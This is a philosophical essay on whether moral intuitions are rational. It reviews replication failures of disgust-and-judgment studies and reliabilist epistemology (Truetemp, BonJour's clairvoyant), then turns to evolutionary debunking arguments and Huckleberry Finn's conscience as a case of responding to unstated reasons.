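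Disgusting tastes and smells produced the largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's review. In the most striking of these studies, 54 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, water or fruit punch, and those who drank the tonic judged more harshly by more than one standard deviation. In 2020, *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, repeated this experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies, using the same six stories as Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. Participants found the tonic thoroughly disgusting, but their average wrongness rating was 70.7, compared with 68.9 for water and 71.3 for fruit punch. The pleasant drink should not have had the highest average if disgust made people harsher.

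Some researchers dispute such failures. One of Schnall's studies had found that washing one's hands softened moral verdicts, but another team found no such effect. Schnall replied in *Clean Data* that most verdicts in the new study were already so severe that there was little room for a difference. This objection is reasonable in principle, but it does little to explain the bitter drink result, because the average verdict there was about 70 out of 100, which left plenty of room for harsher ones.

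It is also doubtful that disgust has a special effect on moral judgment. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. Several kinds of bodily discomfort may therefore influence moral judgments a little. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) still treats it as an open question whether the effects of incidental disgust can be replicated, or are specific to disgust.

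### May's case against the power of disgust

Philosophers had meanwhile relied heavily on the hypnosis experiment, and some wrote that the disgusted participants tended to condemn Dan or judged his actions morally wrong. In *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, May (2014) found that the figures did not support these descriptions. The average rating was 14 out of 100, close to the end of the line labelled "not at all morally wrong". Using more detailed figures from an earlier manuscript of the study, May calculated that about a fifth of the group rated Dan above 15. Only two people rated him above 65.

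May also objects that all the participants in the two experiments were unusually easy to hypnotise, and other people might react differently. Another objection is that, when the stories were analysed separately, only two of the six in the first experiment and one of the seven in the second showed a significant effect on how wrong participants judged the behaviour to be. May admits that there might simply have been too few participants to detect an effect in the other stories.

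May's main argument is that the effect is small. Disgust did not tend to turn a verdict of "permissible" into "wrong" in any of the experiments he reviewed. It made people somewhat harsher about acts they already condemned, or slightly less sure that an innocent act was innocent. He cites an experiment in which people judged a story less severely if it appeared in an easily readable font after three stories that were hard to read. The average fell from 8.70 to 7.54 on a ten-point scale, which looks similar in size to the effects of disgust. A shift of that size would not show that readability is the normal source of moral judgment, and the same goes for disgust.

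May is probably too quick to set aside changes in severity. He says that ordinary people care mainly about whether an act is right or wrong, and much less about how wrong it is. But a parent deciding on a punishment or a juror setting damages needs to know how bad the act was, so a shift of a few points caused by an irrelevant feeling could matter to them. A rating of 20 for Dan may also mean that the reader thought he had done something slightly wrong, since the line had a separate place for "not at all". Still, May's conclusion survives these objections. Experiments in which an irrelevant feeling hardly ever reverses a verdict cannot show that feelings, rather than reasons, normally produce verdicts.

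### The feelings the experiments left out

The best reply from those who give emotion a large role in moral judgment is that these experiments test the wrong feeling. A person who reads about the congressman may already be angry with him, and a pang of nausea may add little to that anger. The added feeling could therefore have a small effect even if the feeling aroused by the story has a large one. Landy and Goodwin concede this point, and say that their analysis cannot settle whether emotion or reason plays the larger role.

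Some evidence suggests that anger matters more than disgust. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* describes a study in which 400 people each read one of 40 stories and rated both their emotions and the morality of the act. Moral judgments were strongly related to anger, but not to disgust. This is only a correlation, and people may be angry because they have judged the act wrong.

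Defenders of emotion can also point to lasting differences between people. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to condemn more severely, with a correlation of 0.23. But Landy and Goodwin suggest that the influence could run the other way. Dog mess on the pavement usually means somebody has broken a rule, so people who judge rule-breakers harshly may notice it more and feel disgusted more often. According to *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, easily disgusted people also give more extreme evaluations of things unrelated to morality, so the connection is not specific to moral judgment.

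According to Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer argue that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and conclude that moral judgments consist of emotions. Eggers finds no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary or that they are sufficient. The argument for sufficiency needs cases like Dan's, in which a feeling alone produces a condemnation, but May's figures show that few participants clearly condemned him.

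But even if Prinz and Sauer are right and May is wrong, it would not follow that most moral judgments are irrational. Readers are angry at the congressman because of the bribes, and they would presumably calm down if they learned that he had refused the money. A judgment that came from this anger would depend on a reason, even if the reader never reasoned about it. Sauer allows for this by identifying moral judgments with "educated intuitions", emotions that people could endorse if they were fully informed and rational. But hardly anyone who learned about the hypnosis would endorse their nausea at Dan.

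### Possible causes and usual causes

Wheatley and Haidt showed that something irrelevant can cause a moral intuition, but an experiment designed to produce such intuitions could not show that this is what usually causes them. They mention other research in which hypnosis changed how people perceived colours. That research gives no reason to doubt that grass is green, because people normally see grass without being hypnotised.

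The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion from studies like these. He argues that because emotions can distort moral beliefs, people need independent confirmation before they are justified in holding them. This is a kind of debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. But sight and memory can go wrong too, and people do not need to confirm everything they see or remember. How much confirmation a moral intuition needs should depend on how often such distortions occur and how much they change people's judgments. Incidental disgust seems to distort moral judgments rarely and only slightly. Assessing other irrelevant influences, such as the order in which people hear about several cases, would require separate evidence.

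Sinnott-Armstrong's worry has some basis, because people cannot reliably tell by introspection which kind of intuition they are having. One participant, who remembered the hypnotic suggestion, reported that the word still caused disgust and affected the ratings. This person would wonder why, "and then make up a reason to be disgusted". So a person's confidence in an intuition is weak evidence that a reason caused it. We could get better evidence by changing the reasons and seeing whether the intuition changes with them.

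The second hypnosis experiment allows a rough comparison of this sort. Without the disgust word, readers gave Dan 2.7 points for wrongness and the congressman 78.9. What the two men did made a difference of about 76 points, while the word added 11 points for Dan and 5 for the congressman. The comparison favors reasons, since few acts differ as much as taking bribes and scheduling discussions. It also doesn't show whether the readers condemned the bribes through feeling or through thought. But their verdicts depended far more on what the characters had done than on whether the story contained the disgust word.

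A verdict can depend on what somebody did and still not be rational, because people may react to features of the act that do not matter morally. Readers who felt no hypnotic disgust gave the second cousins 63 points for wrongness, and it is debatable whether those readers had any good reason to condemn the cousins.

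## The man with the hidden thermometer: being right without knowing why

If those readers were wrong about the cousins, their intuition responded to what the cousins did and still gave the wrong answer. Perhaps, then, whether an intuition is rational depends on how often it is right, not on how it works or whether the person can explain it. Philosophers have tested the same idea about beliefs in general with an imaginary patient called Mr Truetemp.

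Keith Lehrer told the story of Mr Truetemp in 1990, and *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* reprints it. A surgeon implants a small device in Truetemp's head, and Truetemp never finds out. The device measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of it. He is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often. The device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection, and he never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether Truetemp knows this, and answers "Surely not."

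Laurence BonJour had published a similar story in 1980 about a clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's hunches about distant events are always right, but he has no evidence for or against his power. One day he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, sets out BonJour's argument that this belief is irrational. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he thinks so without any reason. If he doesn't, then as far as he knows he has no way of telling where the president is, so he should drop his belief about the president.

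People who judge by moral intuition seem to be in much the same position. A verdict comes to them, they cannot say where it came from, and they accept it.

### Goldman's reliabilism

Lehrer and BonJour aimed their stories at reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman had proposed in 1979. Goldman began with methods that people regard as bad ways to form beliefs, such as wishful thinking, confused reasoning, guesswork, hasty generalisation and reliance on emotional attachment. These often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified by the reliability of the method that produced it. He left the required proportion of true beliefs vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it can be lower than 100 per cent but should presumably be well above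 50.

Goldman added that a person can lose this justification. In one of Beddor's examples, Dina sees a red sculpture and believes that it is red. A staff member then tells her that the sculpture is white and lit by hidden red lights. Dina is no longer justified in her belief, even if the staff member is wrong and she saw the sculpture correctly. Philosophers call such information a defeater.

On Goldman's theory, hunches are a bad way to form beliefs only because they so often mislead people. Moral intuitions look rather like the methods he lists as bad, since they resemble hunches and often involve emotion. But if they were mostly right, they would count as good methods on his theory, along with eyesight and memory.

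### Reliable moral intuitions

David Copp defends a view like this about morality. In an example described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, he points out that people easily recognise dollar bills, although few understand the economic and political conditions that make a piece of paper a dollar bill. Copp thinks at least some people have a similar sensitivity to right and wrong. When they come across thugs burning a cat alive, they notice the cat's pain, conclude that the act is wrong and want to stop it. Their verdict is justified if these tendencies reliably lead them to true moral beliefs, even if they don't understand why the tendencies are reliable.

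Russ Shafer-Landau combines reliabilism with moral realism, the view that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. According to a review of his book *Moral Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he regards some general principles as self-evident, such as that it is wrong, other things being equal, to take pleasure in another person's pain. He thinks verdicts on particular acts are never self-evident, not even the verdict that it would be wrong to blow up the earth tomorrow. But people can know such a verdict without inferring it if they use a generally reliable method of moral thought, even if they do not know that the method is reliable. Shafer-Landau compares this with the practical expertise of mechanics and Latin teachers. A good Latin teacher might hear that a sentence is wrong before she can name the rule it breaks.

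The reviewer objects that this view allows for moral facts that nobody could discover. There may well be undiscoverable facts about distant stars, but the reviewer thinks morality is more like table manners, because people developed both to serve human needs. It makes little sense to suppose that there is a correct way to lay out knives and forks that nobody could ever discover. But moral mistakes seem harder to detect than mistakes about forks. A whole village might be wrong to beat its children and have no way of finding out at the time.

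Haidt's evidence does not count against Copp or Shafer-Landau. As Miller argues, it threatens only subjective rationality. It leaves open how often people's verdicts are right, because Haidt studied where verdicts come from without checking whether they were correct, and no list of correct answers exists to check them against.

### Is a reliable person merely lucky?

Suppose Clara works for a charity, and the director proposes to mention a donor's dead wife in a fundraising letter. Clara feels at once that this would be wrong, though she cannot say why. Suppose too that her intuitions about such things are right 95 times in 100. Like Truetemp, who happens to have a good device, she happens to have good intuitions, but BonJour would say that, as far as she can tell, her verdict is no better than "a stray hunch or arbitrary conviction".

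Clara is lucky to have good intuitions, just as people are lucky to have good eyesight, and people are still justified in believing what they see. If this kind of luck doesn't undermine justification, something else must be wrong with Truetemp's and Norman's beliefs.

Goldman thought that Norman had a defeater, a reason to doubt his belief. A man with clairvoyant powers would surely have noticed by now that his hunches kept turning out right, and Norman has not. Truetemp should similarly know that people cannot normally sense the exact temperature. Beddor tests this diagnosis by imagining Norman as a baby in his crib, who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to notice that evidence of his power is missing, and Beddor is inclined to call his belief justified. If that is correct, the adult Norman's fault is ignoring evidence against his power,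 not lacking evidence for it.

Clara has no comparable evidence against her intuitions. She knows that nearly everybody has moral intuitions, and she has probably thought over many of her own and still agreed with them. She is therefore better placed than Truetemp. But readers who think that even the baby's belief is unjustified will not accept this reply.

Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, argues that Truetemp is not reliable. The device only gives him a thought, which he still has to accept. He does so without reflection, even though the thought puzzles him, and that is not a reliable way to form beliefs. If the surgeon had fitted a faulty device, Truetemp would presumably have believed its readings just as readily.

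Nagel's point applies to moral intuition too. Some of the hypnotised readers trusted their disgust and decided that Dan was up to something. If Clara would trust any such feeling, her reliability depends on how often she has misleading ones. She would be safer if she habitually doubted her intuitions when she was ill, angry or likely to profit from them. She could do this and still be unable to explain her verdict on the letter.

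Other philosophers trace the problem to how Truetemp got his ability. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer leaves out so much that readers make false assumptions about Truetemp's situation, and in particular overlook how much his brain would have to adapt to a new sense. Jack Lyons holds that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. Moral intuitions probably meet this condition, but Truetemp's implant does not. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines a member of a clairvoyant species who is born without the power and gains it an hour later from radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem to him as justified as her relatives'.

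### Which record counts?

A reliabilist judges a belief by how reliable the process that produced it is, but there are many ways to describe that process. In an example that Beddor adapts from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one outside. The process that produced her belief can be described as perception, vision, vision in good light or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. These may differ in reliability, so a reliabilist faces the generality problem of saying which of them determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

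Suppose Clara also condemns Julie and Mark. Her verdict is an example of both "aversion to sexual taboos" and "adults' intuitions about family life". Suppose verdicts of the first kind are right 60 times in 100, and verdicts of the second kind 90 times in 100. If the threshold for a justified belief is 80 times in 100, Clara's verdict is justified under the second description but not the first.

A narrower description does not solve the problem. Suppose there are 100 verdicts of each kind, with 20 in both groups, and 10 of the family verdicts are wrong. Depending on how many of those 10 mistakes fall among the 20 shared verdicts, the narrower group's record could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent right. If we narrow the group to Clara's verdict alone, the record is 100 per cent if she is right and zero if she is wrong. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified,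 which is not what people mean by justification.

One proposed solution relies on people's ordinary descriptions of how somebody formed a belief. Beddor reports that Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how the characters had reached their conclusions. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half of the participants used the same verb. In a second experiment, ratings of how reliable the process was closely matched other participants' ratings of how justified the belief was. But this would not help much with Clara, because people would probably say she "felt" the act was wrong, and they would say the same of almost any moral intuition.

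Lyons's solution is more promising. He thinks the relevant process is the mental process that actually produced the belief, together with psychological variables that affect it, such as attention. Psychologists already distinguish processes this way when they say, for example, that people recognise faces by a different process from the one they use for other things they see. "Adults' intuitions about family life" names a topic and an age group, and there may be no single process behind it. If revulsion at sex between siblings produced Clara's verdict, the reliability of the process depends on how often that revulsion is right. If she sensed a danger to the siblings' relationship, as Railton suggests, it depends on how well she senses such dangers.

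Psychologists could ask Clara about a brother and sister who risk their relationship on a reckless business deal, which keeps the danger but removes the sex. Her answer would help to show which procedure produced her judgment. But the same revulsion could be a good guide when judging sex between parents and their grown children and a bad one when judging sex between second cousins. A reliabilist would still have to decide whether to count those verdicts together.

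### Checking without an answer key

I made up the figures of 60 and 90, but nobody could collect real ones without already knowing which verdicts are right. This is the calibration problem. Truetemp could check his temperature beliefs against a thermometer, but Clara can compare her verdict only with other moral judgments, which also need checking.

Agreement between people does not show that their verdicts are reliable. Suppose two people give yes-or-no verdicts on the same cases, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 4 per cent, so they agree in 68 per cent. When they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time. If each were right only 20 per cent of the time, they would still agree in 68 per cent of cases, but they would be wrong in about 94 per cent of those. Someone who knew only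 how often they agreed could not tell the reliable pair from the unreliable one. If both had learned their verdicts from the same teacher, they would always agree, however bad the teacher was.

Reliabilists can reply that perception has the same problem. People check their eyes by touching things, reading instruments and asking others, but they need their senses for all of this. Beddor argues that our senses still justify our beliefs about the world if they are in fact reliable. If we also have a reliable way of judging their past performance, we can be justified in believing that they are reliable. This would not persuade a sceptic, but on a reliabilist view we can be justified without doing so. The same could be true of moral intuitions.

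The reply works as a defence of the theory, but we have much better evidence that our eyes are reliable than that our moral intuitions are. A man who misjudges the height of a step will stumble, whether or not he trusts his eyes. A man who misjudges whether he may read his daughter's diary may never run into anything that reveals his mistake. He can check some of the facts, such as whether she would mind, and he can ask himself how he would feel in her place. But he needs moral judgment to decide how much her feelings count. The comparison with perception therefore shows that his intuition could be justified, but it gives him little reason to think that it is.

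### Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation

People can sometimes find out that their judgments are unreliable without knowing the right answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People preferred the certain option by three to one. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and their preferences were almost exactly reversed.

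Psychologists call such results framing effects. If one of the programmes is morally better, and the two groups were the same size, about half of the answers must have been wrong, whichever programme it is, which is no better than tossing a coin. If both programmes are acceptable, perhaps nobody made a moral mistake.

Sinnott-Armstrong bases his demand for independent confirmation partly on findings like these. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* presents his argument as a dilemma. If we have no reason to think that our moral beliefs come from a reliable source, they are unjustified. If we do have a reason, it supports the beliefs, so they are justified by inference and not by intuition alone.

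Goldman's theory suggests an answer to both parts of the dilemma. A reliabilist denies that people need a reason to think their beliefs are reliable, unless they have met a defeater. Even when people have such a reason, their justification doesn't have to depend on it. The man who recognises his sister's voice on a bad telephone line may also see her name on the screen, but her voice alone would have been enough to justify his belief that she was calling.

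Learning about framing effects may give a person a defeater for her moral verdicts, but how many of her verdicts it undermines depends again on how we group them. Clara should distrust her quick answers to questions about gambling with hundreds of lives. That doesn't mean she should doubt that torturing a child for fun is wrong, since hardly any change of wording would shift that verdict.

In *Scepticism about Intuition*, Lenman (2015) argues that moral philosophers should rely on judgments that survive critical scrutiny, not on gut reactions. He recalls a scene from the comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* in which a civil servant favours compulsory national service after one set of leading questions and opposes it after another. Lenman thinks the man has simply learned that his opinion was unstable and that he needs to think further. This is a good defence of careful moral thought, but it is less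 help to someone who relies on a quick verdict without examining it, as people often do in everyday life.

### The argument from evolution

A moral intuition might be stable and universally shared and still have an origin that casts doubt on it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, a paper on which values AI systems should have, explain the worry with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief could still be true (one species is in fact native to Australia), but you are no longer justified in holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill:

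1. Natural selection strongly influenced people's moral intuitions.
2. It favoured intuitions that helped people to survive and reproduce, whether or not those intuitions were true.
3. Someone who learns that the origin of a belief had nothing to do with its truth is not justified in keeping it without independent support.
4. People have no independent support for their moral intuitions.
5. Therefore people who learn where their moral intuitions came from are not justified in trusting them.

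Joyce argues that the capacity for moral judgment evolved because it promoted cooperation, so we can explain people's moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. This does not show that moral intuitions are false. Sharon Street argues that if moral truths were independent of our attitudes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if natural selection had led us to them. She concludes that moral truth depends on our attitudes. Other philosophers use such arguments only against particular intuitions, such as the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

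In *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (2013), Shafer-Landau challenges premise 4. He suggests that evolution did not influence many of our best-supported moral beliefs, so we can use them to check the rest. But it is difficult to identify these beliefs. Peter Singer thinks that impartial concern for all human beings is one example, because evolution would not have favoured it. Lenman points out that evolution might have favoured it, because if our ancestors rarely met outsiders, a general concern for other people would have put them at little disadvantage.

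Premise 2 is also open to question. Lenman mentions that evolution may have made people intelligent and perceptive for other reasons, and that they may have used these abilities to work out what is right. The origin of their moral beliefs would then be connected to truth. He admits that people who already believe in moral knowledge will find this explanation more attractive than sceptics will.

But the sceptics rely on assumptions about morality as well. Natural selection presumably favoured parents who felt that they had to look after their children. If parents do have this duty, selection produced a true belief, even though its truth played no part. To show that selection usually produced false moral beliefs, a sceptic would need to know which moral beliefs are true. The calibration problem therefore prevents sceptics from proving that moral intuitions are unreliable, just as it prevents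 their opponents from proving that they are reliable.

A sceptic can still present the argument as a defeater. Klenk, in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, describes a version that applies to people who think their moral beliefs are unlikely to be reliable, given evolution and moral realism. A farmer who has never heard of evolution could then be justified in a moral belief that a philosopher is no longer justified in holding. This is less odd than it sounds, because Dina is in the same position as the philosopher. Other visitors who see the red sculpture but have not spoken to the staff are still justified in believing that it is red.

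### Reliable or rational?

Even if moral intuitions survive these objections and are usually right, it isn't obvious that they are rational. A good thermometer is reliable, but nobody would call it rational. People can also be rational without being reliable. Beddor describes a woman called Renée, whose life seems ordinary although an evil demon causes all her experiences. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. When she seems to pick up her coffee, there is no cup, yet it would be strange to tell her that she ought not to believe there is one.

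BonJour allows that externalists may offer an account of knowledge or justification, but he insists that having a reason is "an essentially internalist notion" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*). Zalabardo replies in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's case against externalism rests on a highly questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require.

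We can doubt that reliability is enough without taking BonJour's side. Objective rationality requires responding properly to the reasons there are, and a verdict can align with a reason without being a response to it. But when Miller argues that Haidt's model leaves room for objective rationality, he asks only whether people's verdicts align with the reasons.

Suppose Ben has come to dislike anyone his older sister frowns at. She is such a good judge of character that his verdicts are right 95 times in 100. While they watch the news together, she frowns at a congressman who took bribes, and Ben feels that the man has done something wrong. A reliabilist can call his verdict justified. But Ben was not listening to the report, and he would have felt the same if the congressman had refused the money and his sister had frowned because of a toothache. The bribes are a good reason to condemn the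 congressman, but Ben was not responding to them. His sister was, and she might have done so without a principle against bribery, much as Huckleberry Finn responds to reasons that his own principles deny.

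## Huckleberry Finn: responding to reasons one's principles deny

Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) is set on the Mississippi in the 1830s or 1840s, when slavery was legal in Missouri. Its narrator, Huck, is a white boy of thirteen or fourteen who has run away from a violent father. He shares a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. They are looking for Cairo, Illinois, where Jim expects to be free.

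As they get near, Jim grows excited, but Huck is miserable. Huck has always believed that slaves are property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who once tried to teach him to read. Then Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and two children, and that if their owner won't sell the children, he will get an abolitionist to steal them. This shocks Huck, because the owner has never done him any harm. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "easy and happy and light as a feather".

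Jim thinks Huck is only going to find out where they are. He puts his old coat in the canoe for Huck to sit on, and calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Two armed men hunting runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them, but "the words wouldn't come", and he says the man is white. When they decide to look for themselves, he begs them to help him tow the raft, because his father is ill and everybody else has refused. They conclude that the father has smallpox, and keep away. Huck returns to the raft sure that he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

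### Sympathy or reasons?

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) reads the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means every sort of fellow-feeling, including pity and a reluctance to bring misfortune on somebody, and he insists that such feelings are not moral judgments. He points out that all the reasons in the passage are on the side of conscience. Huck tells himself that he could have gone ashore and reported Jim, and that Miss Watson never deserved such treatment. When Jim praises him, Huck loses heart without thinking about what he owes a friend.

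Bennett does not think people should always act on sympathy. If a sick child screams and clings to his mother when she tries to hand him to the doctor, it might be wrong for her to give in to her sympathy for him. But people can check their principles against their sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when his experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Huck never thinks of revising his principles. He decides that morality is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes handiest.

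If Huck's reluctance was not based on a reason, he did the right thing by luck. But Bennett infers that there was no such reason from the reasons Huck mentions, and the interviews about Julie and Mark showed how risky that inference is.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck did act for a reason. On the raft he has constantly noticed that he and Jim speak the same language, share the same superstitions, and are ignorant of the same things. Huck never deliberates about this, but it leaves him with the impression that Jim is a person like himself. He has even apologised to Jim, to his own surprise. Arpaly argues that Huck cannot give Jim up largely because he has come to see him as a person. That is a good reason to protect Jim, although Huck doesn't believe it is one and doesn't know he is acting on it. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes accounts like hers as lowering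 the cognitive bar, since they allow that a person can respond to a moral reason without thinking of it as one.

Arpaly is mainly interested in when people deserve praise, and she thinks they deserve it for a right act only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing but deserves no particular praise, and Arpaly thinks this would be so even if the desire for profit reliably led to right actions. She also imagines Ron, an extremist who would like to kill a woman called Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he believes it is wrong to kill Jews, though not people in general. Ron sincerely tries to do what is right, and he succeeds, but the real reason not to kill Tamara doesn't move him at all.

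Arpaly admits that Huck might have protected Jim for no reason. People tend to favour animals with big eyes and babyish faces, and if a similar mechanism had stopped Huck from giving Jim away, he would deserve no praise for it. Asking Huck would not settle whether he acted for a reason, since he attributes what he did to weakness.

### Changing the reason and keeping the rest

A better way to test whether an intuition responds to a reason is to change the reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the intuition changes as a result. Holton gives the core of this idea in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, where he says that if moral reasons moved Huck, he would have acted differently had those reasons been different.

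Huck's reluctance has at least three possible explanations. Arpaly's is that he sees Jim as a person, whom nobody should own. Clarke (2020) suggests in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience* that Huck still accepts slavery but has unconsciously concluded that Jim deserves somewhat better than most slaves get. If slave hunters caught Jim, he would probably end up on a harsh plantation down the river, far from his wife and children, and on this account Huck thinks he should not have to suffer that. The third explanation is that a mere reflex stops Huck from acting against anyone who has thanked him warmly, whatever the consequences.

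The table shows whether Huck would still be reluctant to tell the men about Jim in three variations of the scene. In the first, Miss Watson has freed Jim, and the two men are looking for him to give him his freedom papers. Huck knows this, but Jim doesn't, and he thanks Huck exactly as before. In the second, the men are slave hunters, as in the book, but Jim was asleep when Huck left and never thanked him. In the third, Jim thanks Huck, and the men will take Jim back to Miss Watson, who has promised to keep him near his family for the rest of his life, though still as a slave.

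| | He sees Jim as a person | He thinks Jim deserves somewhat better | Thanks trigger a reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim is already free | No | No | Yes |
| Jim never thanked him | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jim would stay a slave near his family | Yes | No | Yes |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in Huck's reluctance to speak across versions of the case. The men must carry guns in every version. Otherwise, Huck might be less reluctant when Jim has been freed because he is less frightened rather than because Jim is free.

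We can't test how a fictional character would act in other situations, but Twain does change Huck's situation once. The men first ask about the man on the raft, then decide to go and see him. If Huck had only been unable to speak against someone who had thanked him, he would not have needed to do anything more, but he makes up a story that keeps them away. He adapts to the new danger, which suggests that he cares what happens to Jim.

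Choosing between Arpaly and Clarke is harder. Clarke concedes that both views explain the scene with the slave hunters equally well, but he thinks the end of the book favours his. Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom prefers to stage a romantic escape, which takes three weeks, and Huck goes along with it. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, spiders and snakes. Huck never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and when Jim gives up his chance of escape to help the wounded Tom, Huck concludes that Jim must be "white inside".

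These chapters are hard to use as evidence about Huck, because many literary scholars read them as an allegory of how the United States treated freed slaves after the Civil War, and Holton thinks Twain stopped portraying Huck's psychology carefully at this point. Still, they make it doubtful that Huck had fully recognised Jim as an equal.

Clarke says that, if his explanation is correct, Huck does not deserve praise by Arpaly's standard, because Huck is not responding to what makes it right to protect Jim. This seems too strict. Handing Jim over is surely wrong partly because he would face hard labour and separation from his family. If those prospects moved Huck, he was responding to real reasons, even if he missed the most important one. Sympathy as Bennett defines it can also respond to a reason, since Huck's reluctance to bring misfortune on Jim should disappear if he learns that Jim faces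 none.

### Why a good record is not enough

The test also distinguishes responding to reasons from reliably matching them. Ben dislikes anyone his sister frowns at, so his verdicts fail the test however often they are right. He may seem to respond to the congressman's bribes, because his sister would not have frowned if the man had refused the money. But the test keeps everything except the bribes the same, including the frown, so Ben would condemn an honest man.

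Huck, by contrast, is not a reliable judge of slavery. He feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children and, as Clarke points out, shows no sympathy for the children themselves. His record on such matters would give a reliabilist little reason to trust his judgment. But on this occasion his reluctance probably depended on what the men would do to Jim.

Ron fails the test too, although he sincerely accepts the principle he follows. He would have just as much reason not to kill Tamara if she were not Jewish, but he would no longer hold back. So a person can act on a conscious moral principle and still not respond to the reasons that matter.

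Passing the test does not guarantee a correct verdict either. The mother's feeling for her screaming child responds to his fear, which is a reason to keep hold of him, but his illness is a stronger reason to let the doctor examine him. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, discusses a similar problem. Jean gives a friend a lift to spare her the embarrassment of being late for a meeting. This is right, but if Jean would have done it even when something more important was at stake, she was partly lucky to get it right. So we should also vary the reasons on the other side. Suppose Jim had murdered a family upriver and meant to kill again. If Huck would still have protected him, his feeling responded to the danger Jim was in, but not to how much that danger should count.

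### Does Huck have a moral intuition?

A moral intuition is a verdict, and on Arpaly's reading Huck has no verdict in Jim's favour. She says he doesn't believe anywhere in his head that he is doing right. His only verdict is that he should turn Jim in, and his reluctance to do so is his response to the reasons against it. On this reading, the example shows only that a feeling can respond to reasons. To defend moral intuitions, we would have to add that such feelings can also produce verdicts.

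Holton thinks Huck was less sure than this. Huck knows that he and Jim trust each other, which should give him some idea that protecting Jim is good. When Twain read the chapter to audiences on a tour that began in 1895, he had Huck say, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." In his notes for the tour, Twain described a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". If Holton is right, Huck has an intuition in Jim's favour but doesn't trust it.

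Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain intended. That is fair, but a story can't show how real people's minds work. Holton quotes a real case from Twain's childhood in Missouri. When Twain was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly. The slave died within the hour. The boy believed the man had a right to kill his slave, yet the killing seemed "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain".

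The boy's moral judgment contradicted his principles, and he could not state a reason for it. Haidt might have called him dumbfounded. But the man's cruelty was an excellent reason to condemn him, and the boy would presumably not have felt this way if the man had thrown the ore into the river. Twain wrote this about fifty years later, long after he had rejected slavery, so he may have remembered more doubt than he felt at the time.

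### Principles built into the mind

Horgan and Timmons propose what they call morphological rationalism to explain how a reason can affect people who cannot state it, or who would deny that it is a reason. People can think of a principle consciously, or store it in memory and recall it later. Horgan and Timmons think a principle can also be built into the way a mind works, so that the person's thoughts follow it although nothing in the mind represents it.

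A slide rule works in much this way. To multiply two numbers, you slide one scale along another and read off the answer. This works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. That principle isn't written on the slide rule, but the maker built it into the spacing of the marks. People may follow some rules of grammar in a similar way. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could explain why.

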